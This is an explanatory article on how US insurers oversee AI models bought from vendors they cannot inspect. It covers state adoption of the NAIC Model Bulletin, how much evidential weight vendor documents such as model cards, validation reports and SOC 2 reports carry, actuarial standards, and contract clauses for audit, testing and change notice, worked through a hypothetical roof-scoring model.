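# How insurers oversee AI models they buy but cannot inspect, and what this shows about auditing AI suppliers

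## Why insurers rely on models they cannot inspect, and what state bulletins require

Insurers in the United States use statistical and machine-learning models to decide whom to cover, what to charge and how much to pay on a claim. They build some of these models and get many others from vendors, outside companies that supply models, scores or data. Insurance is regulated mostly by the states, each of which has a department that licenses insurers, reviews their prices and examines their conduct. The heads of these departments draft common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), but the texts bind no one until a state adopts them. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a text on insurers' use of AI, the Model Bulletin, and about half the states have since issued it in their own name. Under the bulletin, an insurer is responsible for every model it uses, whether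 bought or built, even if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret.

### From data supplier to policyholder

A purchased score has usually passed through several companies before it affects anyone's premium. A data supplier collects data such as credit histories or aerial photographs. The vendor licenses the data, trains a model on it and sells the model's scores. The insurer combines the score with its own rules for underwriting (deciding whether to cover someone, and on what terms), pricing or claims. That makes the insurer the deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make or support decisions about people. The policyholder sees only the outcome, such as a premium, a non-renewal letter or a settlement offer.

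Insurance statutes generally let the state regulator supervise the insurer, but not the vendor that sells it a model or the companies that supply the vendor's data. The vendor has to disclose only what its contract with the insurer requires, and its licence from the data supplier determines what it is free to disclose.

Insurers commonly buy models that use quite different inputs. Credit-based insurance scores use credit reports to predict insurance losses, whereas ordinary credit scores predict missed loan payments. Roof-scoring software rates a roof's condition from aerial images. Telematics models calculate a driving score from braking, speed and time of day, recorded by a phone or a device in the car. Catastrophe models simulate many thousands of possible years of hurricanes, earthquakes or wildfires and estimate what each year would cost the insurer. Claims tools propose a repair cost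 or settlement amount, and fraud tools flag claims for investigation.

A hypothetical home insurer with 200,000 policies buys a roof-condition score from a vendor that rates houses from aerial photographs. The insurer uses the score in deciding which policies to renew and at what price. It receives a single number for each house and sees neither the photograph nor the model that produced the number.

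Buyers can have different levels of access to a model. The hypothetical insurer has the least. It supplies an address, and the vendor picks the photograph and returns a score. With black-box access, the insurer could choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but could not see the code, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or the training data. It could then submit two photographs of the same roof, one in sun and one in shade, and see whether the score changed. Full access would add the code, parameters and training data, so a reviewer could try to trace a wrong score to its cause. Documentation does not depend on the level of access, since a vendor may provide a long technical description of a model and still refuse to let the buyer run it.

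### How much insurers buy

Since 2021, groups of states have surveyed insurers about AI through the NAIC, one line of insurance at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) brings the four surveys together. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), summarized the newest, on health insurance, in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

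| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | Use AI, plan to, or are exploring it | Standard regression models count as AI | Have vendor contracts that limit disclosure to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | No | Not asked |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | No | About 16% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes | 2–4%, depending on the operation |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes | About 12% |

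Published figures on AI use among health insurers differ. Humphreys counted 86 of 93 companies as using AI, planning to use it or exploring it, which gives the 92% in the table. Cole and colleagues put 78 companies, or 84%, in that category. An NAIC press release (2025) gives 84% as the share already using AI, so the lower figure probably covers only current users, while the higher one also includes companies planning to use AI or exploring it.

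The percentages are also hard to compare across lines of insurance, because the life and health surveys counted generalised linear models, a regression technique insurers have long used in pricing, while the car and home surveys left them out. The states surveyed mainly large companies. The home survey, for instance, covered only insurers with at least $50 million in homeowners premiums, so the figures are weak evidence about the small insurers that have the least bargaining power with vendors.

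The health survey has the clearest figures on how much of this AI comes from outside companies. Insurers reported that they had developed 55% of their models internally with third-party components and 13% jointly with a third party, while third parties had developed another 15%. Insurers had developed only 10% entirely on their own, and the remaining 7% fall into none of these groups. Outside companies therefore had some part in at least 83% of the models.

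Cole and colleagues report that car and home insurers mostly used in-house models to assign and approve claims, and mostly third-party models to set settlement amounts and detect fraud. Home insurers relied on vendors more than car insurers did to detect fraud in third-party liability claims (89% against 60%). More than 90% of car, home and life insurers used third-party AI for targeted online advertising, where a mistake does the consumer little harm compared with a mistake in a settlement amount or a fraud referral. The car and home figures date from 2021 and 2023 and probably understate current use.

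### Why the workings stay closed

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason insurers cannot inspect the models they buy. A customer or competitor who had a model's parameters could use it without the vendor. Secrecy also protects fraud tools, because people who know what triggers a referral can avoid it. State regulators accept the commercial argument in principle. Wisconsin's version of the Model Bulletin, the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), lists transparency among the priorities of AI governance while "recognizing that proprietary and trade secret information must be protected".

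Licensed data is a separate obstacle, because a vendor that is willing to share it may not have the right to. A roof-score vendor that licenses its photographs from an aerial survey company may not be allowed to pass them on. If the hypothetical insurer asked for the photograph behind a disputed score, the vendor could refuse because of its license, not because of the model.

Vendors also build models with parts they did not make. A vendor may start from an image-recognition model that another company trained, or send addresses through someone else's mapping service, and it can document these parts only as far as their makers have. The health survey suggests this is common, since more than half of the models it covered were in-house products with third-party parts. Even a contract that gave the insurer everything the vendor had would not let the insurer inspect these parts.

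Contract clauses that expressly keep information from regulators seem to matter less than one might expect. As the table shows, about 16% of home insurers reported having such clauses in vendor contracts when asked about rate filings, the submissions in which an insurer gives the regulator its prices and their justification. The share among life insurers was 2% to 4%. But the question covers only part of the problem, because an insurer may be free to show the regulator everything it holds and still have almost nothing to show, like the company with a list of 200,000 numbers.

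### What the law already requires

The binding duties come from insurance statutes that apply to all decisions, with or without AI. Wisconsin's bulletin relies on a statute on unfair trade practices, a regulation on settling claims, and a rating law under which rates must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Other statutes give the department power to examine an insurer's conduct and require the insurer to report each year on its corporate governance, including its oversight of AI. An insurer must meet the standards for its decisions "regardless of the tools and methods Insurers use to make such decisions". The NAIC also says in an issue brief that existing law applies whether a human, an algorithm or a third-party vendor makes the decision. The hypothetical insurer therefore cannot answer a complaint about a premium by saying that a vendor supplied the roof score.

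Insurers routinely discriminate by charging more for riskier houses. This becomes unfair discrimination under the law when an insurer treats people of similar risk differently, or when it uses a characteristic that the law forbids, such as race. Suppose two roofs are equally sound, but one stands under trees and the software mistakes the shadows for damage. If the owner of the shaded house pays more, the insurer has treated similar risks differently, even though it never saw the photograph.

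The harder case is a score that uses no data on race but is lower, on average, in neighbourhoods where one racial group lives. If the score does predict losses, whether it breaks the law depends on the state and the statute. Colorado and New York have written their own rules on this. Wisconsin's bulletin repeats the prohibition on unfair discrimination without defining the term. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is a little more explicit, mentioning both unfairly discriminatory rates and rates that discriminate on the basis of protected classes.

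### What the Model Bulletin adds

In addition to these laws, the Model Bulletin sets out how regulators expect an insurer to manage its AI. Under Wisconsin's version, all insurers authorised to do business in the state "are expected to develop, implement, and maintain a written program", called the AIS Program. Senior managers who answer to the board should run this program, which should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, validate them and retest them where necessary, whether it developed or bought them. It may scale its controls to the risk to consumers, and it should weigh its reliance on third parties among other factors.

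The programme is meant to reduce the risk of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", defined as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so a high premium for a roof that really is failing does not count.

The bulletin has three provisions on third-party AI. First, the insurer should carry out due diligence on the vendor and its product, so that decisions made with the product "will meet the legal standards imposed on the Insurer itself". Second, "where appropriate and available", its contracts should give it a right to audit the vendor or to receive "audit reports by qualified auditing entities", and should require the vendor to cooperate when regulators inquire into the insurer's use of the product. Third, the insurer should use these rights, through audits or other checks that the vendor is meeting its obligations.

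The condition "where appropriate and available" greatly weakens the contract terms. If a vendor refuses audit rights to all its customers, the term is not available, and an insurer that signs without it has arguably not gone against the bulletin. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023), a law firm's memorandum, notes that the bulletin places no direct requirements on vendors and reports a concern that smaller insurers lack the market power to make vendors comply. That concern led the NAIC to set up a task force on third-party data and models and, later, to propose a registry of vendors.

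An examiner who looks into a purchased model can ask the insurer for:

- its due diligence on the vendor and on the vendor's data or model;
- the contract, including any terms on warranties, data sourcing, intellectual property, confidentiality and cooperation with regulators;
- audits or other checks of the vendor's compliance;
- records of validation, testing and auditing, including tests for model drift, the loss of accuracy that sets in as conditions move away from the training data.

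For any specific model under examination, bought or built, the examiner may also request information about the source and provenance of the data used to develop it. The hypothetical insurer could find its contract and its due-diligence file in an afternoon. Where the vendor got its training photographs, and who labelled the damaged roofs in them, it could report only if the vendor had told it. The bulletin contains no exception for a buyer in this position, and no procedure by which the examiner could get the answer from the vendor instead. (The NAIC has since drafted a standard questionnaire for such inquiries, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.)

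The bulletin is guidance. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* reported that it is neither a model law nor a regulation, and that Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, described it to her colleagues as "an interpretive bulletin". Insurers may show that they comply with the law through "alternative means", and Wisconsin's office writes that its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices". The bulletin sets no numerical thresholds or test scenarios. Wisconsin "encourages" testing for errors and bias but does not require it. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the first draft had acknowledged that a lack of reliable demographic data makes such testing difficult, but the NAIC removed that passage.

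The bulletins expect insurers to have an AIS Program, but lacking one does not by itself break the rating or trade-practice laws. An insurer without one is still in a poor position, because examiners can ask about its AI anyway, and it will have few records with which to defend a decision. Having a program, however good, does not make an unfairly discriminatory rate legal.

Insurers seem to have found it easier to adopt written principles than to test their models. In the health survey, nearly 92% of companies told regulators that they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's. Of the 84 that answered the questions on testing, 59 said they audited their models and 53 said they kept documentation on unfair discrimination. These are the companies' own reports, and an audit of a model with third-party components may not have covered those components.

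### Which states have adopted it

The NAIC's newest adoption list (2026) has 25 entries as of 1 May 2026: 24 states and the District of Columbia. Hawaii joined most recently, in December 2025. The list separately records insurance-specific rules or guidance in California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which leaves 22 states, including Florida and Georgia, with neither. Published counts vary partly because some sources count the District as a state. Cole and colleagues, writing of August 2025, and a 2025 Holland & Knight article on Mondaq both give 24 states, but the correct count was 23 states and the District.

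The bulletin applies to every insurer licensed in an adopting state, including those based in states that have not adopted it, so Sullivan & Cromwell expected most insurers that operate in several states to come under it soon. It does not cover surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that licensed insurers decline.

States have also changed the wording of the NAIC's model bulletin. Connecticut made the largest change noted here by requiring its domestic insurers, those organised under Connecticut law, to file a certification by 1 September each year. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) lists this among the notable deviations from the NAIC's version. Connecticut also expects insurers to specifically address testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination in their AIS Programs, whereas Wisconsin encourages testing.

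On the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* form, an officer declares either that the insurer uses no AI within the bulletin's scope or that its use is "substantially consistent" with the guidance. In the second case, the officer ticks one of three boxes: the insurer has an AIS Program, is "currently establishing" one, or complies by alternative means, which it must explain. The officer also promises to produce the records listed in the bulletin on request. The form has no question about vendors, and the hypothetical insurer could complete it truthfully without ever having tested its roof score. Connecticut may soon require more than this certification. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that the state had proposed continuing tests of insurers' AI and mechanisms to halt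 unauthorised AI actions.

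## The documents vendors provide and what they prove

An insurer that cannot inspect a model has to start with the vendor's documents. Under the Model Bulletin, insurers should carry out due diligence on vendors but can choose how, so the documents differ from one purchase to the next. A fairly complete set would include answers to the insurer's questionnaire, a description of the model, a statement of where the data came from, a validation report, a summary of bias tests, a security certificate and a signed statement that the product complies with the law. Most regulatory audits of AI also use documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against several sets of rules.

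### Questionnaires, model cards and data statements

The insurer writes the due-diligence questionnaire, and the vendor's sales or compliance staff usually answer it. The answers record what the vendor claimed on a given date, which helps if a claim later proves false, but they do not show that any claim is true. The simplest check is to ask for the documents that support each answer, such as the test results behind a claim of high accuracy.

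Evidence on how vendors answer such questions comes from other sectors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies. Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 forms earned the top mark. Twenty-two forms contained little or no relevant information on training data, and 21 gave no performance results. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

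The form is voluntary, and the coalition publishes many of the answers, so some vendors treated it as advertising. An insurer that asks in private, with a sale at stake, may well learn more. Some officials also learned more by asking again when an answer was vague.

A model description usually comes from the developers, often as a model card. This is a short summary of what the model is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it should not be used. Developers of general-purpose models publish longer versions called system cards. The card can establish the model's purpose and the meaning of its output, which may be important to the hypothetical home insurer. If the vendor built its roof score to choose houses for inspection, it expected a wrong score to lead to one unnecessary visit, but an owner could lose the policy if the insurer uses that score in renewals. The insurer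 can check the description by submitting the addresses of a few houses whose roofs it knows well.

Hospitals buy models on similar terms. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documents for 12 widely used models from one vendor, Epic Systems, with 15 published guidelines, which together list 220 items to report. The median document supplied 39% of the items that applied to its model, even though the reviewers marked generously. For example, they gave a document credit for describing tests in a new setting if it merely told customers to contact a support representative. After the researchers discussed their findings with Epic, the company added confidence intervals and details on missing data, so specific requests can produce better documents.

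The vendor writes the data provenance statement, partly from what its own suppliers report. It covers the sources and dates of the training data and the vendor's rights to it. For a roof score, it should name the aerial survey company, the dates of the flights, the regions they covered and the people who labelled the damaged roofs. The statement does not prove that the labels were right. The insurer could pick 50 houses it insures and ask for the date and source of the photograph behind each score, although the supplier's licence may prevent the vendor from handing over the photographs.

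A vendor may also be unable to complete the statement. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026), a trade group, told the NAIC that many vendors use technologies or platforms they "do not control or cannot fully document". Some of these technologies come from public sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that nearly all the Hugging Face models it examined had basic identifying details, but the information that belongs in a model card had the largest gaps.

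### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The vendor's data scientists, or a consultant the vendor hires, write the validation report. It can establish how well one version of a model performed on one set of cases.

Suppose the report on the roof score gives a single figure, 92% accuracy for all states together. If 8% of the roofs in the test were failing, a useless program that rated every roof sound would also be right 92% of the time. The insurer therefore needs two error rates: how often the software passes a failing roof, which costs the insurer money, and how often it fails a sound one, which harms the homeowner.

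Even a good model may do worse for one insurer than the vendor's figure suggests. A vendor that pools data from many customers gets a larger test, but the average then depends on the mix of houses. Say the software is right about 95% of roofs in the open and 80% of roofs under trees, and a fifth of the vendor's test houses stand under trees. The average is 92%, which implies 16,000 wrong scores among the hypothetical insurer's 200,000 policies. If three-fifths of the insurer's houses stand under trees, its average is 86%, and it gets 28,000 wrong scores. The vendor's figure misleads the insurer even though the vendor reported it honestly. The gap could be wider if the insurer covers a type of roof that was rare in the training data, because the 95% and 80% rates might not hold for those roofs.

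The insurer can narrow the uncertainty with a few follow-up questions.

| Question to the vendor | What the answer could change |
|---|---|
| Which houses did you test, and how did you choose them? | If they came from inspections that insurers ordered because they suspected damage, the figure does not cover ordinary renewals. |
| What period do the photographs and outcomes cover? | Old photographs miss recent storms and repairs. If the test years overlap with the training years, the insurer should ask for a test on later data. |
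| What counted as a correct score? | Agreement with a person who looked at the same photograph is weak evidence, since both may take a shadow for damage. An inspector's visit is better evidence of the roof's condition, and later claims are better evidence for pricing. |
| Where did you draw the line between a sound and a failing roof? | If the insurer refuses renewal at a different score, the vendor's error rates do not apply to its decisions. |
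| What were the results by region and roof type, and how many houses were in each group? | The insurer could recalculate the average for its own houses and stop using the score where it performs badly. Small groups prove little: 45 correct scores out of 50 slate roofs fit a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. |
| What did you do with houses whose images were missing or obscured? | If the vendor dropped them, the 92% covers only houses with clear pictures. If the product gives the others a regional average, the insurer should send an inspector instead. |
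| Which version did you test? | If the vendor has retrained the model since, the report covers an earlier product and the insurer needs a new one. |

Vendors' standard documents may leave many of these questions open. In the hospital study by Lu and colleagues, one of the 12 documents gave statistics on missing data, four gave results for separate groups of patients, and four described a test on outside data. Only five of the 11 documents to which the question applied identified the model's version. None of the 12 gave confidence intervals, which would have helped readers judge how much chance could have affected the results.

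The insurer can also run its own test of the figure. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance suggests comparing a model's performance during development with its performance in use, or measuring it against expert review. The hypothetical insurer could send inspectors to 500 houses and compare their findings with the scores. That would give it its own estimate of the model's accuracy to within about three percentage points, enough to tell 86% from 92%. It would have to choose the houses at random rather than use inspectors' existing files, which probably contain too many roofs that someone already thought were bad.

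### Bias summaries

A bias test summary also comes from the vendor or its consultant. It can show whether scores or error rates differed between particular groups in the vendor's test. To interpret it, an insurer needs to know which groups the vendor compared, how it determined who belonged to each and which measure it used. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still lead to very different rates of non-renewal, for instance if one group lives in older houses. Some summaries contain no results. One vendor in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process", which describes a procedure but doesn't show whether it works.

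Errors in the outcome data can hide bias even from a careful test. If the people who labelled the photographs mistook shadows for damage, and one group lives mostly on shaded streets, the software could agree with the labels equally often for every group while underrating that group's roofs. Lu and colleagues likewise argue that comparing performance across groups of patients does not reveal bias in how the outcome was measured.

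The vendor also tests only the score, whereas the law applies to what the insurer does with it. An insurer that combines the score with its own rule on the age of a house could create a racial difference that was absent from the vendor's data. To check for this, the insurer has to repeat the comparison on its own renewals and prices, which is difficult if it does not record its customers' race.

### Security certificates and legal attestations

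The security certificate is often the only document in the file that an independent party has examined. In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's management describes its system and asserts that its controls work, and an outside accountant gives an opinion on both. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked throughout a stated period. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant uses criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the vendor met its own service commitments.

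None of these criteria covers whether a prediction is right or whether it treats groups fairly. "Processing integrity" sounds closest, but the accounting firm Baker Tilly defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised to meet the company's objectives. A roof-score system can meet that definition by running the right photograph through the approved model and delivering the result to the right customer, even if the score is wrong because the model mistook a shadow for damage.

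Buyers rely on security certificates anyway, partly because nothing comparable exists for model behaviour or bias. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often use outside certifications, such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, as a shortcut for judging vendors. In a February 2026 letter to the NAIC, the American InsurTech Council proposed a safe harbour from vendor regulation for companies with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 (another information-security standard) or a similar certification. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, suggested in its own letter that month that security certification be treated as a "seal of approval". Either proposal would give a vendor credit for protecting its roof score from hackers, even if no one had checked whether the score was right.

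The report is good evidence about security itself if the insurer reads it rather than relying on the badge. The insurer should check which criteria and period the report covers, what failures the accountant found and whether the vendor left out subcontractors. The carve-out method allows vendors to do this, so a roof-score vendor could exclude the company that stores its photographs.

The insurer should also check who did the audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. According to Inc., Delve disputes this and attributes similarities between reports to standard templates. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants,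 which sets the standards for SOC work, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor.

The last document, the attestation of legal compliance, is usually a sentence or two signed by an officer of the vendor. It shows that the vendor was willing to make the statement, and the contract may give the insurer a remedy if the statement is false. Because the legality of the insurer's use of the product depends on the state, the line of insurance and the decision the insurer makes with the score, the attestation cannot establish it. An insurer can ask which statutes the vendor reviewed, which uses it considered and what tests it ran. If the vendor has no such analysis, the attestation provides no evidence beyond the questionnaire.

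### Ranking the evidence

The strength of a document depends on how easily someone could find out that a claim in it is false, and its title is a poor guide to this. The list below ranks documents from weakest to strongest as evidence for claims about accuracy and fairness.

| Strength | Kind of evidence | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assertion without support | Legal attestation; questionnaire answer such as "highly accurate" |
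| 2 | Specific description that the insurer can partly check | Model card; data provenance statement |
| 3 | Vendor's test result, with the method, population and version | Good validation report or bias summary |
| 4 | The same kind of result from an independent tester | Outside review of the model |
| 5 | Result the insurer can reproduce on its own customers | Insurer's comparison of scores with inspections or claims |

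The roof vendor's 92% comes from a validation report, but it belongs in the first row because it is stated without the population tested or the method used. The table omits the SOC 2 report, which would rank fourth on a question about security but is not evidence of accuracy or fairness. The insurer's own test ranks above an independent review here because it measures performance on the houses the insurer covers, even though a reviewer with full access to the model may understand its faults better than the insurer could.

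### The actuarial rule for relying on someone else's model

Actuaries, who set and justify many of an insurer's prices, have professional standards for using models they did not build. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994, many actuaries concluded that past losses were a poor basis for pricing catastrophes and turned to computer simulations built by other specialists. The Actuarial Standards Board, which sets standards of practice for US actuaries, adopted its first standard on using such models in 2000, and two standards now cover the subject.

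The broader one, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, or ASOP 56, has applied to models of all kinds since October 2020. An actuary who relies on a vendor's model, and has limited ability to get information about it or understand its workings, should disclose the extent of that reliance. The actuary should also make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding of the model", including as appropriate:

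- the purpose for which the developer built it;
- how it operates in general;
- its major sensitivities and dependencies;
- its key strengths and limitations.

The actuary should then make practical efforts to follow the rest of the standard, including its provisions on testing and validation. Several of the methods it lists require no access to the code. The actuary can compare the model's output with actual results, vary the inputs to see whether the output changes as expected, or run a different model on the same cases.

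For the roof score, the insurer's pricing actuary might record that the vendor built the score to select houses for inspection, that shade tends to lower it, that its data included few slate roofs and that nobody at the insurer has examined the model. The actuary would then compare the scores with the insurer's own roof claims. The standard's rule for setting assumptions likewise lists a company's own experience first, if relevant and reliable, and otherwise industry experience "properly modified to reflect the circumstances being modeled". By that reasoning, an actuary should adjust a 92% average before applying it to a heavily shaded set of houses.

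*Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) applies only to catastrophe models and prevails over ASOP 56 where the two conflict. Under the standard, actuaries should find out which fields of expertise went into the model, whether it follows generally accepted practice in those fields and how much independent review it has had. They should consider known disagreements among experts and whether the model has been certified against any industry or regulatory standard. They should also validate the output, and their reports should disclose the method used to validate a model that experts developed. Proprietary models are not exempt, and an actuary who documents the work should record the steps taken to comply "in light of proprietary aspects" of the model.

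These standards are more exact than the Model Bulletin about what a buyer should learn, and an insurer could adopt them for models that no actuary handles. But they bind only actuaries, so they don't cover a claims department that buys a fraud tool without involving one. Under ASOP 56, an actuary should make a reasonable attempt to understand a model, but the standard does not expressly forbid using the model if that attempt fails. ASOP 41, a separate standard on communications that the Actuarial Standards Board is revising, also allows an actuary to state reliance on another source and disclaim responsibility for an assumption, but the insurer cannot disclaim its responsibility for the price.

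### Requests for a standard disclosure

Insurers have asked regulators to help them get better documents. On 6 February 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies cover about one in three Americans, commented on the NAIC's draft plan to register vendors. It urged the NAIC to support requiring vendors to give insurers standardised disclosures, arguing that incomplete or inconsistent details make it harder for insurers to oversee vendors, manage risk and demonstrate compliance. It wants a standards body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop model cards or similar reporting tools. It also asked that vendors tell insurers, subject to confidentiality, when regulators raise concerns about a product.

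A common format would let the hypothetical insurer compare two roof scores line by line and notice what one vendor had left blank. But more than half the vendors gave no performance results on the GovAI form, which was already standardised. Its open text boxes let them answer in general terms, and they had a reason to be vague because their answers would be published. A card for insurance would probably work better if it required figures and went to customers in confidence.

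A model card for insurance would also have to be short, since few vendors could supply all 220 items that Lu and colleagues collected, and few insurers could use them. According to *PASTA*, existing templates emphasise technical capability over legal obligations. An insurance version would therefore need added fields, such as which decisions the vendor tested the score for and which states' rating laws it considered.

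## Contract terms that give access, notice and remedy

A standard disclosure form would help insurers only if vendors had to complete it, and at present usually only a contract can require that. An insurer can request things its contract does not entitle it to, but the vendor can refuse.

The Model Bulletin recommends only two kinds of contract term, audits and cooperation with regulators. It mentions others, such as warranties and confidentiality, only among the terms that examiners may ask to see. It offers no model wording for any of these terms. The table gives illustrative wording for the roof score, which costs the hypothetical home insurer $300,000 a year, and the kind of counter-offer a vendor might make.

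| Clause | Wording that could work | Likely counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | Once a year, and after any serious error, the insurer may read the vendor's test records, error reports and list of data sources. | A copy of the vendor's SOC 2 security report |
| Testing the model | The insurer may submit photographs of its own choice to the version in use and keep the results. | A demonstration by the vendor's staff |
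| Independent auditor | An auditor acceptable to both sides may examine the model under a duty of secrecy and report its findings to the insurer. | A report from an auditor the vendor has already hired |
| Documents and test results | The vendor must deliver the reports named in the contract at signing and after each retraining. | Whatever the vendor gives all its customers |
| Disclosure to regulators | The insurer may give regulators the vendor's documents and its own test results. | Disclosure only after the vendor has had time to object |
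| Cooperation with inquiries | The vendor must answer regulators' questions about the score and its development, even after the contract ends. | "Reasonable" cooperation at the insurer's expense |
| Change notice | Sixty days before a change that would move over 1% of the insurer's houses across its renewal threshold, the vendor must send the old and new scores. | Release notes after the update |
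| Vendor's suppliers | The vendor must obtain the same access and notice from any company whose data or model affects the score. | "Reasonable efforts" to do so |
| Warranty of legal compliance | The vendor promises that the score uses no characteristic forbidden in the listed states and that it has run the listed bias tests. | A promise to obey the laws that apply to the vendor |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays for refunds, penalties and legal costs that result from a fault in the score. | Cover for intellectual-property claims only |
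| Liability cap | The vendor's liability for faulty scores stops at an agreed multiple of the annual fee, and the vendor insures that amount. | One year's fees, with no liability for indirect losses |
| Suspension and exit | The insurer may stop using and paying for the score once it finds a serious fault, and may keep past scores. | Termination if the vendor fails to fix a breach within 30 days |

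### What an audit right covers

An insurer whose contract grants "audit rights" without further detail may have only the right to read files. These can reveal a lot. For example, the test log for the roof score might show that the vendor dropped every house with an obscured image before calculating its 92% accuracy. But the log cannot show how the current software scores a shaded roof, and the vendor decides what the log includes.

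To learn how the software treats shade, the insurer must submit its own photographs. A right to inspect records does not cover such testing, and a ban on reverse engineering elsewhere in the contract may prohibit it. Even with an express right to test, submitting thousands of photographs may cost too much if the vendor charges for every score. If the vendor supplies a separate test copy, the insurer needs some assurance that it matches the version in use.

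A vendor may be willing to show its code, parameters and training data to an independent auditor who has promised secrecy and will report only findings. The contract has to specify what the auditor will examine and how much the report must contain. Otherwise the vendor could get a clean report on its data security and present it as an audit of the model. The contract should also allow the insurer to show the report to regulators.

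The bulletin accepts an auditor's report in place of an audit right, but does not define who is qualified to write one or what it should cover. According to three Fenwick & West lawyers in Insurance Day's *Legal Focus*, the stricter first draft called for reports "confirming the third party's compliance with standards" and for vendors to maintain AI programmes to the same standard as insurers. The version from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance includes neither, so a vendor could offer a SOC 2 report and argue that it has met the audit provision.

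It is unclear how often insurers use their audit rights. The NAIC's health survey counted insurers that audit their models, but it did not separate audits of vendors from checks on the insurer's own software. Under the bulletin, insurers can also use "other activities" to confirm that a vendor meets its obligations, so an insurer could hold an audit right for years without using it.

In a November 2023 letter (NAIC, 2023), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked that insurers decide for themselves when an audit was necessary, and that "due diligence" replace "audit" in the list of records that examiners may request. Wisconsin's version of that list still mentions audits, so an insurer that has never used its audit right may have to admit this to an examiner.

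### Answering the regulator's questions

A broad confidentiality clause may cover the insurer's own test results as well as the vendor's documents. The hypothetical insurer could then breach its contract by showing a regulator that the roof score is unreliable for roofs under trees. An express right to disclose solves this, but only for material the insurer already holds. The insurer also needs a clause naming the documents the vendor must supply, because a promise of "standard documentation" may not include error rates by region or roof type.

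Insurers' trade groups proposed letting vendors send secret material directly to the regulator. The Insured Retirement Institute (2023), which represents companies that provide and sell annuities, suggested this in September 2023, and the American Council of Life Insurers drafted a sentence to allow it two months later. Wisconsin's version omits that sentence, but its allowance for "alternative means" of compliance might cover the practice. Direct delivery would give the regulator what it asked for, but the insurer, which relies on the score every day, would learn nothing unless the vendor also had to give it a summary.

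LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a large vendor of data and scores to insurers, opposed putting any contract terms in the bulletin. It argued in its letter to the NAIC that listing the terms would in effect force insurers to renegotiate all their contracts or justify each missing term. It also objected to examiners asking for vendor contracts, which it called confidential and proprietary. The NAIC kept both provisions.

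The cooperation term in the bulletin covers inquiries "related to the Insurer's use of the third-party's product or services". A vendor could read this narrowly and refuse to discuss how it built the model, so the contract should expressly cover the model's development. The duty to cooperate should also outlast the contract, because an examiner may ask about decisions from several years earlier.

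The NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) published a draft plan to register vendors. It would make insurers responsible for having contracts that give them and regulators access to "necessary" information. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association replied that the draft does not settle whether insurers or regulators decide what is necessary, which could complicate negotiations with vendors. An insurer can make disputes less likely by listing in its contract the documents the vendor must provide.

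### Notice of changes

Suppose the vendor retrains its roof software, and accuracy rises from 95% to 98% for roofs in the open but falls from 80% to 75% for roofs under trees. A fifth of the vendor's test houses are under trees, so average accuracy in its tests rises from 92% to about 93%. Three-fifths of the insurer's houses are under trees, so average accuracy for the insurer falls from 86% to about 84%, and the number of wrong scores rises from 28,000 to 31,600.

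The vendor could honestly call this update an improvement. If the contract requires notice only of "material" changes and lets the vendor decide what is material, the insurer may never hear of it. The wording in the table avoids this by requiring the change to be measured on the insurer's own houses. The insurer would also need to keep the old version running while it checks the new scores. If a state approved the insurer's prices based on the old version, an unannounced update could leave the insurer charging prices it has not filed.

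The registration plan would require vendors to notify regulators of material changes to a model or dataset. That provision does not mention the insurers that use the model or dataset, so insurers would still need a notice clause in their vendor contracts.

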